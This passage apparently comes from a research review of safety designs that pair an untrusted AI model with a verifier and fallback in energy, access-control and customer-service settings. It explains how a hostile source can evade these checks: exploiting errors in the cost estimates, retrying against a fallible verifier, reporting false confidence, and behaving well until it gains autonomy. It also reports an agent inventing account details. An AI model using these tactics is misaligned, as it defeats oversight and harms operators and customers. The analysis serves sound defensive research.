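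The two sources also had different tolerances, 0.15 for the language model and 0.04 for the hold rule. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal ones:

| Tolerance | Hold rule, total time | Qwen3-8B, total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.79× | 1.85× |
| 0.08 | 1.78× | 2.03× |
| 0.15 | 1.79× | 2.02× |

The language model needs less time than the hold rule at all three tolerances, but the difference is only about 3% at 0.04, compared with around 12% at the other two. The difference is larger in the average over runs, though at 0.04 its interval barely excludes zero.

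Such small differences are sensitive to how the runs are timed. The fallback's solver averaged 28 seconds per decision in the main runs with the hold rule and 11 seconds in the runs with the language model, although the fallback acted about equally often in both. This gap would be hard to explain if both sets of runs had the same baseline, so Zhou and colleagues may have timed them under different conditions. The comparison between the two speedups would then be less precise than it looks.

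The language model's speed also came with higher regret. At the headline settings, the model's regret averaged 2.1% and reached 15.5% in the worst run, while the hold rule's averaged 1.5% and never exceeded 1.8%.

A small language model with no training in power systems still beat the hold rule on total time, although the two avoided almost the same share of fallback computations, about 64%. The hold rule did so in stretches averaging 15 steps, and the language model in stretches of about 5. The language model may have been faster because it avoided more of the slow computations, perhaps when plants had to start or stop and holding was no use.

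The system saves time only when it skips the fallback's computation. When Zhou and colleagues gave the language model's proposal to the solver as a starting point, scheduling was slower than without it. A standard method that reuses the fallback's last plan until something unexpected happens gave a speedup of at most 1.07. When they repeated the experiment on a second system with 100 generators, the speedup was 2.09, but the proposals came from the hold rule, so this result doesn't show whether the language model's advantage would carry over.

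### What zero violations can tell us

The verifier uses the same equations as the simulation, except in a separate test where the researchers added errors on purpose. We should therefore see no violations in the 50 runs if the software has no serious bugs and the fallback always has a permitted action. This means we don't need the usual statistical inference from 50 runs without a violation, which is that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 6% of runs contain one. The same was true of the gate in the simulated electricity market.

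The violation counts are therefore mainly a test of the code. They also give some evidence about the fallback, since a run that reached a state with no permitted action would have counted as a failure. The verifier here can check a four-hour draft exactly because it has the household's consumption for all four hours. With a real battery, nobody knows that consumption in advance, so the verifier would have to leave a margin or check each step again before it is executed.

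The results on cost and speed are more informative, because no theorem fixes them in advance. But they come from small models without written reasoning, so they may be a poor guide to what stronger models could do. *Verifier-Based Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Reasoning Models for Thermal Energy Storage Control* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026) tested larger models on a similar task, though without a verifier and fallback to protect the system during operation. The models decided each hour how hard a heat pump should run to store cooling energy for an office building, with the aim of using electricity when it caused the least carbon emissions.

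GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, came close to the best possible schedule without any training for the task, while the schedule from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, caused more emissions than a building with no storage. An openly available reasoning model's schedule produced 70.5 kg of carbon dioxide, 16% above the optimum of 60.8 kg. After the model was trained on only 30 prompts, that fell to 61.2 kg. If a model like this replaced Qwen3-8B in the battery experiment, we expect the savings would move towards the bottom row of the table for the artificial source. Nobody seems to have tried this or independently replicated the original experiments.

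### Similar designs with other sources

*SiLR* (2026) comes closest to an independent test of the same idea. A language model proposes changes to a simulated power grid, and the verifier tries each change on a copy of the simulator before it is applied to the original. If the verifier rejects a change, the model may propose another within the same step. The grid starts with broken constraints and the model has to repair it, so the first premise of the safety proof fails. The verifier therefore also admits actions that leave some constraints broken if they bring the grid closer to a permitted state.

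Other designs resemble parts of the experiment:

- In *TwinGridShield* (2026), the verifier also checks commands for a power grid on a model of the network, and released no unsafe command within the limits of what it models. Its proposals came from a random generator, and tests with language models are still to come.
- *ThermoLLM* (2026) has a language model plan the heating and cooling of a simulated five-zone building. The model plans 75 minutes ahead in steps of 15, but the system executes only the first step, so it forgoes the savings from longer drafts. If the reply is invalid, a rule takes over.
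- *Large Language Model-Empowered Intelligent Agent for Adaptive Fast-Charging Control of Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026) uses fixed limits on current, voltage and duration as the verifier. After two unreadable replies, the simulated battery charges gently for a minute. During training, the model loses points whenever the limits have to correct it, so it should gradually learn to make proposals that need no correction.

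These results all come from simulations. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of research on heating, ventilation and air conditioning, finds that evidence from real buildings comes mostly from one programme. The reported energy savings were 47.9% in an office over about seven and a half weeks, with people still involved in the decisions. The review considers it more credible to have language models propose actions for a simulation, an optimisation program or a person to check than to let them control a building on their own.

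*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) tests newer models in a different field, using language models to propose repairs for faults in computer systems. Suppose a database's main server stops answering. If it has crashed, another server should take over. If it is still working but has lost part of its network connection, a takeover could leave two servers accepting conflicting changes. The language model proposes an action, along with a step-by-step argument based on signed measurements. The verifier checks every step, requires evidence from several independent measuring systems, and allows the action only if it is safe under every explanation consistent with the evidence. Otherwise, it orders another measurement or leaves the decision to a person.

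He and Yu compared a single Claude Sonnet 5.5 with a group of five copies and with a mixed group that also included other Claude 5.5 models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Over five repetitions, the system made 465 attempts at incidents in which the verifier's assumptions held, and it executed no unsafe action in any of them. The single model repaired 43 of 45 repairable faults, while each group repaired all 45. As in the battery experiment, changing the source of proposed actions affected how much got done but not safety. Unsafe actions did get through in the incidents where He and Yu deliberately broke the assumptions. They also wrote all the incidents, so real faults may be messier.

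### Does anyone who can write the verifier need a language model?

A verifier for the battery needs the equations, the limits and the recoverable states. An engineer who has all three could write an optimisation program instead of using the language model. Zhou and colleagues already use such a program as their fallback.

Their results support this objection, at least for the battery. With a tolerance of 0.04, the forecast source saved 60% of the fallback computations with 0.6% regret, and the network that imitates the fallback saved 87% with 0.8% regret. The language models had a looser tolerance of 0.08 and saved 53 to 70% with 2 to 9% regret. These figures come from different sets of runs, but the simpler sources are clearly at least as good and take far less computation to run.

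He and Yu accept the objection for small problems with well-structured data, where they write that an ordinary program is faster, cheaper and more reliable. Their tests support this. In 20 repetitions of a set of 12 incidents, Claude Sonnet repaired 60 of 80 repairable faults. It missed the other 20 because it left out part of the argument that the verifier needed. A helper program of about 70 lines filled in the missing steps from the same rules and measurements, which raised the total to 80 of 80. They concede that, on a real database cluster, a conventional program using the same three signals would have made the same decision as the language model. The cluster's own software also replaced a crashed server in about 10 seconds, while the version with the language model took about a minute, partly because it had to wait for a time limit to expire.

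For larger problems, checking an argument can be much easier than finding one. The same is true of plans in the blocks problem that Samani and Atkeson use. Their validator only has to confirm that each move in a finished plan obeys the rules and that the last one reaches the goal, whereas a planner has to search through many possible sequences of moves.

He and Yu compared two ways of finding the necessary arguments in 16 cases, which had 33 observations, up to 250 irrelevant rules, and arguments of one to four steps. A program inside the trusted core derived everything it could until it reached a fixed limit on its work. With the highest limit they tried, it found the arguments in 8 cases, and in none of those with 80 or more irrelevant rules. An untrusted source that searched backwards from the goal found them in all 16, and the verifier checked each result in less than a third of a millisecond.

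This is good evidence for having an untrusted source, but the source in the experiment was an ordinary program. He and Yu acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well language models find such long arguments among hundreds of irrelevant rules. Somebody who accepts their reasoning could still use a conventional search program as the untrusted source. That program wouldn't need verification either, so it could be as large and complicated as its developers liked.

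They also argue that language models can use text that conventional rules can't interpret. Incidents often begin with a customer's complaint, an error log or a page of instructions, and a language model can use these to suggest where to look and what to try. The verifier doesn't need to understand the text, because it checks only the proposed action and the signed measurements. If the model misreads the complaint, the worst result should be a useless proposal.

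How much a source can add also depends on how good the fallback is. The battery's fallback is safe and close to the cheapest controller available, so a source can usually only save time. A fighter jet's fallback, by contrast, can't fly a mission. Engineers who can write a verifier and a safe but crude fallback still need something to do the job itself. If the job involves goals or instructions in ordinary language, that may well be a language model.

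A language model can also help without taking part in every decision. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), language models write a list of control rules, and a verifier checks the list and guides repairs until it passes. The system can then run on the rules alone. Lists written by GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed verification on 68 to 94% of new problems in two simple grid worlds, a higher share than decision trees or reinforcement learning policies achieved. No controller passed in long games of Pac-Man. Writing the rules once would make more sense for a household battery than asking a language model every few hours, because the battery faces a similar problem every day. Rules written in advance would be less useful for faults that nobody has seen before, because they have to exist before the fault occurs.

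## What harm can a bad source still do?

If the verifier is sound, a bad source can't break a stated constraint, but it can still slow the system down, run up costs, and cause damage that no constraint forbids. The battery and power-plant experiments included programs designed to waste time and money. The best evidence of damage outside the constraints comes from studies of access rules and customer-service agents.

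### Attacks on speed

Zhou and colleagues' strongest attacker, which knew the entire trusted core, broke no constraint in 100 battery runs and 50 power-plant runs. But the verifier rejected everything the attacker proposed, so the system saved no fallback computations.

The system is then slightly slower than it would be without a source, because it still waits for each useless draft and checks it. For the power plants, Qwen3-8B's drafts took about a quarter of a second per decision to write and check, while the fallback took 11 seconds.

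Losing the speedup can invalidate the safety guarantee if the fallback can't keep up on its own. Suppose one server computes the fallback for 100 buildings, and its owner has bought only half the capacity this would take because good proposals usually save 60% of the work. One faulty update to the source could make all 100 buildings need the fallback at every step. Half the computations would then arrive late, and the safety proof would no longer apply because it requires a fallback action at every step. Engineers therefore have to provide enough computing power for a source that contributes nothing, even if a good source would save electricity and free the server for other jobs.

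### Permitted but expensive

A source can waste money without being malicious. As the previous section showed, using an ordinary forecast without a cost check cost 44.5% more than using the fallback. In the worst 5% of runs, the extra cost was above 58%. Zhou and colleagues tried drafts of one, two, four and eight steps, but shorter drafts didn't help. The battery did the same thing each time because every action in the drafts was permitted.

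They also trained a neural network to write drafts that were permitted but expensive. Executing all of these drafts cost 57% more than the fallback, compared with 44% more for the forecast. The cost check removed nearly all of this extra cost. With it, the attacker's regret was 1.4% on average and 2.2% at the 95th percentile, and the system still saved 33% of the fallback computations.

Other attackers searched directly for the most expensive drafts the system would accept. In the power-plant task, one version had to keep its drafts within a local cost budget. Its regret was 1.4%, compared with 2.6% in the same tests for the hold rule, which leaves every plant as it is. It also saved 98% of fallback computations, compared with 93% for the hold rule. This attacker was a weak test because it did better than a rule that isn't designed to cause harm, and the budget probably restricted it too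 much.

The version without a budget is more worrying. It caused no violations either, but every stretch of steps that the system accepted from it exceeded the nominal cost allowance. Zhou and colleagues don't report its regret, so the loss could be a few percent or much more. It presumably passed the cost check because the check uses estimated costs, while the later audit used actual costs. The attacker had access to the network that produces the estimates, so it could look for states where the estimates were too low.

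### How much can the source add to the bill?

Zhou and colleagues derive an upper limit on the extra cost by adding up the whole run piece by piece. Let $V(s)$ be the true cost of finishing the run from state $s$ if the fallback makes every decision. A *segment* is a stretch of steps that the system accepts from one draft. Segment $i$ starts in state $s_i$, ends in state $s_i'$ and costs $g_i$. If the system knew $V$ exactly, the acceptance rule from the previous section would become

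$$g_i \le V(s_i) - V(s_i') + \tau\, V(s_i)$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. A segment may therefore cost as much as it takes off the remaining bill, plus a small percentage of that bill. A fallback step gets no such allowance. It costs exactly what it takes off the remaining bill, as long as the fallback behaves the way $V$ assumes. Any excess is called *repair slack*, and we can set it to zero here.

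Now add up all the segments and fallback steps. Each one begins where the last one ended, so the remaining bills cancel in pairs, until only the bill at the start of the run is left. That is $J_F$, the cost with the fallback alone. For a run with $N$ accepted segments and total cost $J$, this gives

$$J - J_F \le \tau \sum_{i=1}^{N} V(s_i)$$

In practice the system has only an estimate of $V$. Suppose it can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. At the start of a segment the estimate may be $\epsilon$ too high, at the end it may be $\epsilon$ too low, and the tolerance then applies to a bill that is $\epsilon$ too high. Each segment can therefore cost up to $(2 + \tau)\,\epsilon$ more:

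$$J - J_F \le \tau \sum_{i=1}^{N} V(s_i) + (2 + \tau)\,\epsilon N$$

Take a run with three accepted segments, a tolerance of 0.04 and an estimation error of up to €1:

| Accepted segment | Remaining bill at its start | Allowance | Effect of estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €4.00 | €2.04 |
| 2 | €80 | €3.20 | €2.04 |
| 3 | €50 | €2.00 | €2.04 |
| Total | | €9.20 | €6.12 |

The run can cost at most €15.32 more than the fallback alone. If the first segment begins at the start of the run, the fallback alone would cost €100, so regret is at most about 15%.

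The limit grows with the number of segments, which the source influences. Suppose the system accepts 24 single-step segments in a row while the remaining bill falls evenly from €100 to zero. The allowances then add up to €50 and the estimation errors to €49, so the bill could almost double without exceeding the limit. The number of segments also differs between honest sources. In the main power-plant runs, the segments the system accepted from Qwen3-8B were about a third as long as those from the hold rule, so the estimation error counted about three times as often for the language model.

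A designer could prevent this by giving the source one budget for the entire run. The system would add the cost so far to the estimated cost of the rest, and accept a segment only if the total did not exceed 104% of the first estimate. In the example, the extra cost would be at most €6.04, however many segments there were. But a source could still use up the whole budget early and leave the fallback to do the rest of the work.

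### Does the cost limit hold for every source?

Zhou and colleagues write that all their guarantees depend only on the trusted parts. We think this is true of safety but not of the cost limit, at least not in the same sense. The premises of the safety proof cover every state that admitted actions can reach. The cost limit requires a small estimation error only at the states where accepted segments start and end, and the source helps choose those states.

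Suppose the fallback would need €100 for the rest of the run, so the cost check accepts any draft with an estimated total of up to €104. An attacker proposes a draft that costs €30 and empties the battery just before the most expensive hours. The fallback always avoids this situation, so the network has had little training on it. The network estimates €70 for the rest of the run, but the true figure is €95. The system accepts the draft because the estimated total is €100, but the actual total is €125. The formula still holds, but $\epsilon$ is now 25 instead of 1, so a single segment can add as much as €55.

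The statistical version of the limit has the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues recorded 408 states from battery runs that used only the fallback, and compared the estimated remaining cost with the actual remaining cost in each. Conformal calibration turns such errors into a margin that should cover the error in a new state with a chosen probability. On another 408 states from fallback runs, the margins meant to cover 80% and 90% of the errors covered 82% and 90%.

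These percentages hold elsewhere only if the new states resemble the calibration states as if both were drawn from the same pool. A hostile source can steer the system toward states unlike those used for calibration. Even with an honest source, the cost check tends to select states whose remaining cost it underestimates, because drafts that end in those states are more likely to pass.

The small number of calibration states also limits the method's guarantee. With 408 states, the chance that a new state's error exceeds every recorded error can be as high as 1 in 409. A 24-step run has up to 25 states in which a segment can start or end, so the chance of at least one such error can be around 6%. By this calculation, no choice of margin gives more than about 94% confidence for a whole run.

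A stricter cost check, which adds the error margin to the system's estimates, reduced the forecast source's regret from 0.63% to 0.02%, but it also reduced the share of fallback computations saved from 60% to 37%. In 30 audited runs, all the accepted segments stayed within the calculated limit, compared with 93% without the margin. But the margin comes from the same network as the estimate, so an attacker could look for states in which both are wrong.

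Engineers could instead calibrate with the actual source in control. The result would apply only to that source, as with the reliability estimates of Samani and Atkeson. A malicious source could also behave well until the calibration was over. The other option is to bound the estimation error in every reachable state. This may be feasible for a single battery, where engineers could compute the remaining cost on a fine grid of charge levels. But 100 power plants that can each be on or off have more than $10^{30}$ combinations.

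### Harm that no constraint names

Even a perfect cost check covers only the costs it includes. Suppose the household's bill includes electricity but not battery wear, and the source repeatedly proposes charging and discharging 4 kWh. If the battery loses 10% of the energy each time and electricity costs €0.30 per kWh, one cycle costs €0.12. With €10 remaining on the bill and a tolerance of 0.04, the allowance for one segment is €0.40, enough for three pointless cycles. Both checks would allow these cycles, even though they make the battery age faster.

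A bad source can also cause damage outside the house. If 500 homes use the same source and each may draw up to 4 kW from the grid, the source can make them all draw 4 kW at the same moment. Each home's verifier would correctly approve its own draw, but the total of 2 megawatts may overload a local transformer whose designers assumed that households would peak at different times.

In *Generation, Not Selection*, Kumar, Sundaram and Sural (2026) measured this kind of gap in a different setting. Organisations often want to replace an old system of access permissions with a short list of rules, such as "contractors may use the test environment". They can derive the rules from a log of requests that the old system granted or denied. In the study, various sources proposed rules, and a verifier discarded every rule that would have granted a denied request in the log. Another program then chose a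 small set of the remaining rules that covered the granted requests.

The proof has the same form as the safety proof. No rule that survives the verifier grants an observed denial, so no collection of these rules does, whatever proposed them. Kumar and colleagues point out that this leaves open what happens to requests that aren't in the log. They therefore set aside some denials, 120 per run, and counted how many of them the finished rules would grant. There were two invented organisations, with five runs for each:

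| Source of the rules | Observed denials granted | Unseen denials granted, IT organisation | Unseen denials granted, financial firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that generalises from single requests | 0 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Program that compares groups of requests | 0 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Language model (Claude Opus 5) | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Language model and group comparison together | 0 | 1.3% | 0.2% |

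The guarantee is the same in all four rows, but the worst source let through about 30 times as many unseen denials as the language model. The choice of source can therefore greatly affect security without changing the guarantee. The experiment is small and uses nine hand-written correct rules for each organisation, so the exact rates may not carry over to real logs.

None of these sources was hostile. A hostile source could propose a useful rule but leave out one important condition. Suppose finance staff may open payment records, but only on company devices. If the log contains no denied request from a private device, a rule that omits the device condition passes the verifier. The selection program may choose it over the correct rule, because a broader rule covers more of the permitted requests.

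A guarantee about unseen requests can hold for any source, but it takes much more data. If future denials resemble those in the log, a standard statistical argument covers all possible lists of nine rules at once, so it doesn't matter who wrote them. The verifier for the IT organisation had 480 denials. By our calculation, this is only enough to show with 95% confidence that the rules grant no more than about 31% of unseen denials. Lowering that bound to 1% would take around 15,000 denials.

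### Blocked actions and finished tasks

A language model that acts as an agent may take dozens of steps to complete one task, and checking each step does not check the task as a whole. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Verifier Tax*, using agents in simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agent had to confirm the customer's identity and get explicit consent before changing an order, and it was not allowed to make up names or account numbers. In two of the three designs, a verifier checked each action before it was carried out and told the agent what was wrong with any it rejected.

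With GPT-OSS-20B in the online shop, the verifier blocked 94% of the actions that broke a rule. The agent reached the right result in about 20% of tasks, but in fewer than 1% without breaking a rule along the way. This rate of safe success was never higher than 5.3% across both models and both businesses.

These results don't contradict the safety proof, because the system didn't meet the proof's premises. The verifier was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt, so it was not an exact test. The system also had no trusted fallback. If the verifier rejected three attempts at the same step, the system executed the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs, and the success rates barely changed when Sah and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

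A verifier that blocks 94% of forbidden proposals is also less reliable over a whole task. If an agent makes ten forbidden proposals and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it blocks all ten is about 54%. Even when it does, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task, which these agents rarely did. An exact verifier would prevent every unsafe success, but the share of safe successes might stay just as low.

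Without a verifier, the agents completed between 0 and 2.6% of tasks safely. Adding one never lowered that rate, but it did increase computation, since the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), summarises the finding as enforcement reducing safe success, but the figures don't support that wording.

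Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single unreplicated study. They mention two other tests with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while respecting all the safety constraints. In the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary ones, so the particular agents may be part of the problem. The two models in the customer-service study are also small, and stronger ones might recover from a refusal more often.

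Some harm comes from combinations of actions that are each harmless. If an agent may refund up to €50 without approval, it can make ten refunds of €45 and give away €450. Dantas and colleagues note that the most mature systems for checking agents during operation give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. Such a system would allow all ten refunds unless it kept a running total.

### Why not write more constraints?

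Engineers could turn harms like these into constraints if they have anticipated the harms and can measure them. They could limit the battery's cycles per day, the neighbourhood's total imports, and each customer's total refunds. The safety proof would then cover these limits for every source.

Sah and colleagues suggest such a constraint for invented account details, the most common violation. An ordinary program would check that every identifier the agent uses already appears in the record of the conversation or the database results. It must also check where the name and postcode used to look up an account came from. In one run without a verifier, the customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The lookup put the account's data into the record, so a program that checked only later actions would let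 the agent continue.

More constraints usually mean more refusals, including refusals of useful actions. A limit of one battery cycle per day prevents pointless wear, but it also prevents a second cycle on a day with two price peaks. In the access study, the language model's rules for the financial firm granted 0.3% of unseen requests that should have been denied, compared with 1.3% for the program that compares groups of requests. But they refused 2.5% of unseen legitimate requests, compared with 0.5% for the program. Using both sources together improved both figures, so the trade-off can sometimes be avoided.

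A new constraint can also make the guarantee unavailable. In the earlier example, the battery holds 6 kWh at the start of hour 2 and has to supply 2 kWh in each of the next two difficult hours. Suppose the household raises the minimum reserve from 1 kWh to 5 kWh to prepare for a power cut. The battery would then need 9 kWh at the start of hour 3, but it can't charge in hour 2 because the house already uses everything the grid can supply. No fallback can satisfy the new constraint from this state, so the system starts outside the set of recoverable states.

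Somebody also has to translate the requirements into a form the verifier can check. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations followed the rules of the language, but only 25% had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but a verifier with a mistranslated constraint will reliably enforce the wrong rule, so it can allow harmful actions and refuse harmless ones.

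How much refusals reduce an agent's usefulness depends on what the system does next. The survey describes Agent-C, which has the language model replace a forbidden action with a permitted one. With GPT-5 as the agent in similar customer-service tasks, the share of cases that followed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcement therefore doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although Dantas and colleagues also consider the evidence for such perfect compliance very uncertain.

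### When there is nothing exact to check

Sometimes nobody can write the constraint because the information it would depend on doesn't exist yet. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted program has computed it and it has passed a check. They acknowledge that this rule can't apply in the same way to a language model's wind forecasts. Before the wind blows, a verifier can only test whether the forecast has the right format, lies within the possible range and is consistent with past data.

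A correctly formatted answer can still be wrong. In one example, a language model asked for four electrical quantities returned all four with the right units, but it gave the reactive power as 100 units when the correct figure was about 155. The answer was within a plausible range, but a verifier could have caught the error because the other quantities determine the correct value. A forecast of tomorrow's wind can't be checked this way because no such equation exists for it.

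Suppose a wind farm can produce up to 100 megawatts and the source forecasts 60 for tomorrow at noon. This forecast passes every available test, even if the farm then produces only 15. A dishonest source could do more damage with small errors, such as adding 5 megawatts to every forecast. If normal forecast errors have a standard deviation of 15 megawatts, the average error would take about 36 independent forecasts to reach two standard errors from zero. During that time, the grid operator would be buying too little power from other plants.

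Engineers can keep such a forecast out of the safety argument by having the verifier assume that the wind farm produces nothing and require enough power from other plants to meet demand. A bad forecast would then affect only costs, but the operator would have to keep more plants ready than it usually needs. This is the same approach as giving the battery's verifier its own upper limit on the load.

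That solution doesn't work when the question is what somebody wants. If a person asks a robot for "the cup" and there are two cups on the table, no program can verify which one they meant. Samani and Atkeson describe a planner called KnowNo, in which a language model scores the possible actions and the system keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. The designers use example instructions with known answers to set the threshold, so that the actions kept have a chosen probability of including the right one. But this probability holds only for instructions like the examples, and a new language model needs a new threshold because the scores come from the model.

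## When does the guarantee come to depend on the source after all?

The safety proof covers every source because it assumes that the verifier never admits an action it should refuse. Many practical checks, such as a statistical test or a second language model, are right only most of the time. The source can then affect safety by how many attempts it makes, what information it gives the verifier, and which of the verifier's mistakes it finds. In a draft preprint from September 2026, Wan and colleagues work out what a fallible verifier must achieve for its guarantee to cover every source.

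### Retrying until something passes

Imagine ten full water tanks, each with its own level sensor. Pumping more water into any of them would make it overflow. The verifier reads the sensor of the tank the source wants to fill, and refuses if the tank looks full. Because of noise, a full tank looks safe 5% of the time, so each proposal has a 5% chance of a *false admission*, meaning that the verifier accepts an action it should have refused. If the source tries one tank after another, the probability that at least one proposal gets through is

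$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

With 50 tanks it is 92%. A planner that moves on to its next option after a refusal does the same thing without being hostile, and so does a language model that writes several drafts.

These figures assume that the sensors err independently. If all ten always erred together, the probability would stay at 5%, because either every proposal would pass or none would. In the worst case, no two sensors ever err at the same time, so the ten 5% chances add up to 50%, and with 20 tanks an overflow would be certain.

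Repeated tests often fall between these extremes. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) simulated a test that decides whether a new control policy for a robot should replace the old one. The software checked the results after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and adopted the new policy as soon as it seemed significantly better. With twelve independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, the software would wrongly adopt an equally good policy 46% of the time. The simulated rate was lower, at 16%, because each check reused the earlier trials, but that is still about three times the intended 5%.

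The quality of the source also matters. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate how often the accepted action is wrong if the system retries until something passes. Let $e$ be the source's error rate, $a$ the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong proposal, and $r$ the probability that it rejects a right one. In each attempt, a wrong proposal passes with probability $ea$ and a right one with probability $(1-e)(1-r)$. The share of accepted actions that are wrong is therefore

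$$q = \frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)(1-r)}$$

With the same verifier throughout, and both of its error rates at 5%, this gives:

| Source's error rate | Accepted actions that are wrong | Average attempts per accepted action |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5% | 2 |
| 90% | 32% | 7 |
| 99% | 84% | 17 |

Requiring each proposal to pass three independent checks would reduce the 84% to about 1.4%, though it would take around 115 attempts to get an action accepted. But a language model that checks the same proposal three times may well repeat its mistake, in which case the checks are not independent.

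The formula also assumes that the source's error rate is constant. When Zhao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on long chains of calculations, its error rate varied sharply along the chain. An average error rate can therefore hide the situations where retrying is most dangerous, those in which the source is nearly always wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed the effect of source quality in programming tasks. They ran a larger set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. The weaker the language model, the more of its programs failed the larger set. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. This may be true, but the formula predicts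 the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally easy to catch.

Existing records may not show how much harm retries would do, because if an agent has never had a proposal refused, they can't show what it does after a refusal. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a log of 7,200 runs of an agent in an isolated computing environment. They couldn't decide from the log alone whether either of two verifiers that allow retries would be acceptable. They then reran only the blocked runs from saved states, which gave the same decisions as live tests with about half as many calls to the agent.

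### Judging the whole set

For the water tanks, the 5% error rate is correct, but it doesn't measure the risk from a source that can retry, because such a source needs only one bad action that the verifier would accept. Wan and colleagues therefore consider the set of all actions a verifier would accept at a given step. They call an action *viable* if it breaks no constraint and the fallback can still take over afterwards. A verifier is *setwise sound* at level $\alpha$ if the probability that this set contains a non-viable action is at most $\alpha$. For the ten tanks, that probability is 40%.

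Their theorem states that, for the most harmful source possible, the probability of executing a non-viable proposal is exactly the probability that the set contains one. The proof has two steps:

1. **No source can do worse.** The system executes a proposal only if it is in the set. If it executes a non-viable proposal, the set must therefore contain a non-viable action.
2. **Some source does this badly.** Imagine a source that knows the true state of the system and the whole set. If the set contains a non-viable action, the source proposes it. Otherwise, it proposes some fixed default action. If the default is in the set, it is viable, and if it isn't, the fallback acts. This source gets a non-viable proposal executed exactly when the set contains one.

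So a limit on this probability holds for every source if and only if the verifier is setwise sound at that level.

The "necessary" half assumes a source with more information than real sources usually have. Suppose the set contains ten actions, one of them non-viable, and the source has no information about which one it is. If it chooses at random, it picks the non-viable action only 10% of the time. Engineers who could prove that the source lacks this information could use a weaker verifier, but their safety case would again depend on the source. With the full tanks, the source's lack of information would not protect the system, because every action the verifier could admit is bad.

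A verifier can be setwise sound without listing the set. If it applies an exact check to one proposal at a time, every proposal that could pass is viable, so retries are harmless. This is why Synergistic Simplex can safely let the source propose again after a refusal.

### From bad actions to broken constraints

The theorem's other half concerns violations. For any source, the probability of at least one violation during a run is at most

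$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta$$

Each term stands for something that can go wrong in the trusted core:

- $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the verifier considers possible. For example, the battery holds 5 kWh when the verifier is working with a range of 5.5 to 6.5.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the verifier's calculation goes wrong at step $t$, so that its set contains an action that isn't viable in every state it considers possible.
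- $\eta$ is the probability that the engineers' safety certificate fails, for instance because a disturbance is larger than they allowed for and the fallback can't cope.

If none of these things happens, every executed proposal is viable and the fallback acts only when it can keep the system safe. The probability that at least one happens is at most the sum. The sum does not depend on which source is in use, as long as the engineers have shown that each number holds for every source.

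Suppose that in a run of 1,000 steps, $\Gamma$ is 1%, $\eta$ is 0.1%, and the verifier's calculation has a 0.01% chance of error at each step. The bound is then 11.1%, and 10 percentage points of it come from the errors at each step. When the state is known and the check is exact, as in the classic Simplex design, the bound is just $\eta$.

Under this half of the theorem, a non-viable action lacks a certificate, but it may still be harmless. In the battery example, starting hour 3 with 4 kWh isn't viable because the house may use 6 kW in each of the next two hours. If it uses only 5 kW, all constraints still hold. Setwise soundness is therefore necessary for a source-independent limit on uncertified actions, but a system without it doesn't always violate its constraints.

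### Evidence from the source

Suppose the verifier skips its check whenever the source reports at least 99% confidence. A hostile source would always report 99%, and an honest one may be confident and wrong. Wan and colleagues point out that such a rule lets a source bypass the verifier by reporting high confidence, so no limit below 100% can hold for every source.

Information from the source is safe to use if it can only remove actions from the set, as with the confidence estimates in Google's cooling software. A host can also safely run a program that comes with a proof, since the host checks the proof itself. Engineers can test any rule that uses information from the source by asking whether the guarantee would still hold if the source lied.

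A good track record is also evidence from the source. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticises letting an agent act without approval after ten clean runs. An agent that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of ten successes in a row. Even if its failure rate is known to be at most 0.5% per action, its chance of failing at least once in 100 independent actions can be as high as 39%. If the agent's actions resemble each other, it takes more clean runs to establish a low failure rate. No number of clean runs would be enough for a hostile agent that knows the rule and waits until it can act without approval.

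The source can also affect the verifier's measurements without giving it any information. Suppose the verifier estimates the battery's charge by adding up the energy that flows in and out. The error grows by up to 0.1 kWh a day until the battery is full and the verifier can correct the estimate. A source that never fills the battery could let the error reach 2 kWh after 20 days. The verifier must therefore widen its margin over time or occasionally force a full charge. A margin calibrated with a source that fills the battery every day would be too small for this source. For the same reason, Wan and colleagues require the error range to hold for every source.

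### Learned scores as safety checks

Because Zhou and colleagues keep their learned cost estimate out of the safety check, errors in it can't cause a violation. If a network's score decided safety instead, a low average error rate would give little protection. Even if the network recognised 99.9% of dangerous actions, a source that tried 1,000 different dangerous actions would probably find one it misses. A source with a copy of the network could search for errors before proposing anything. Because the network gives the same answer to the same input, the source could reuse an error whenever the situation recurs.

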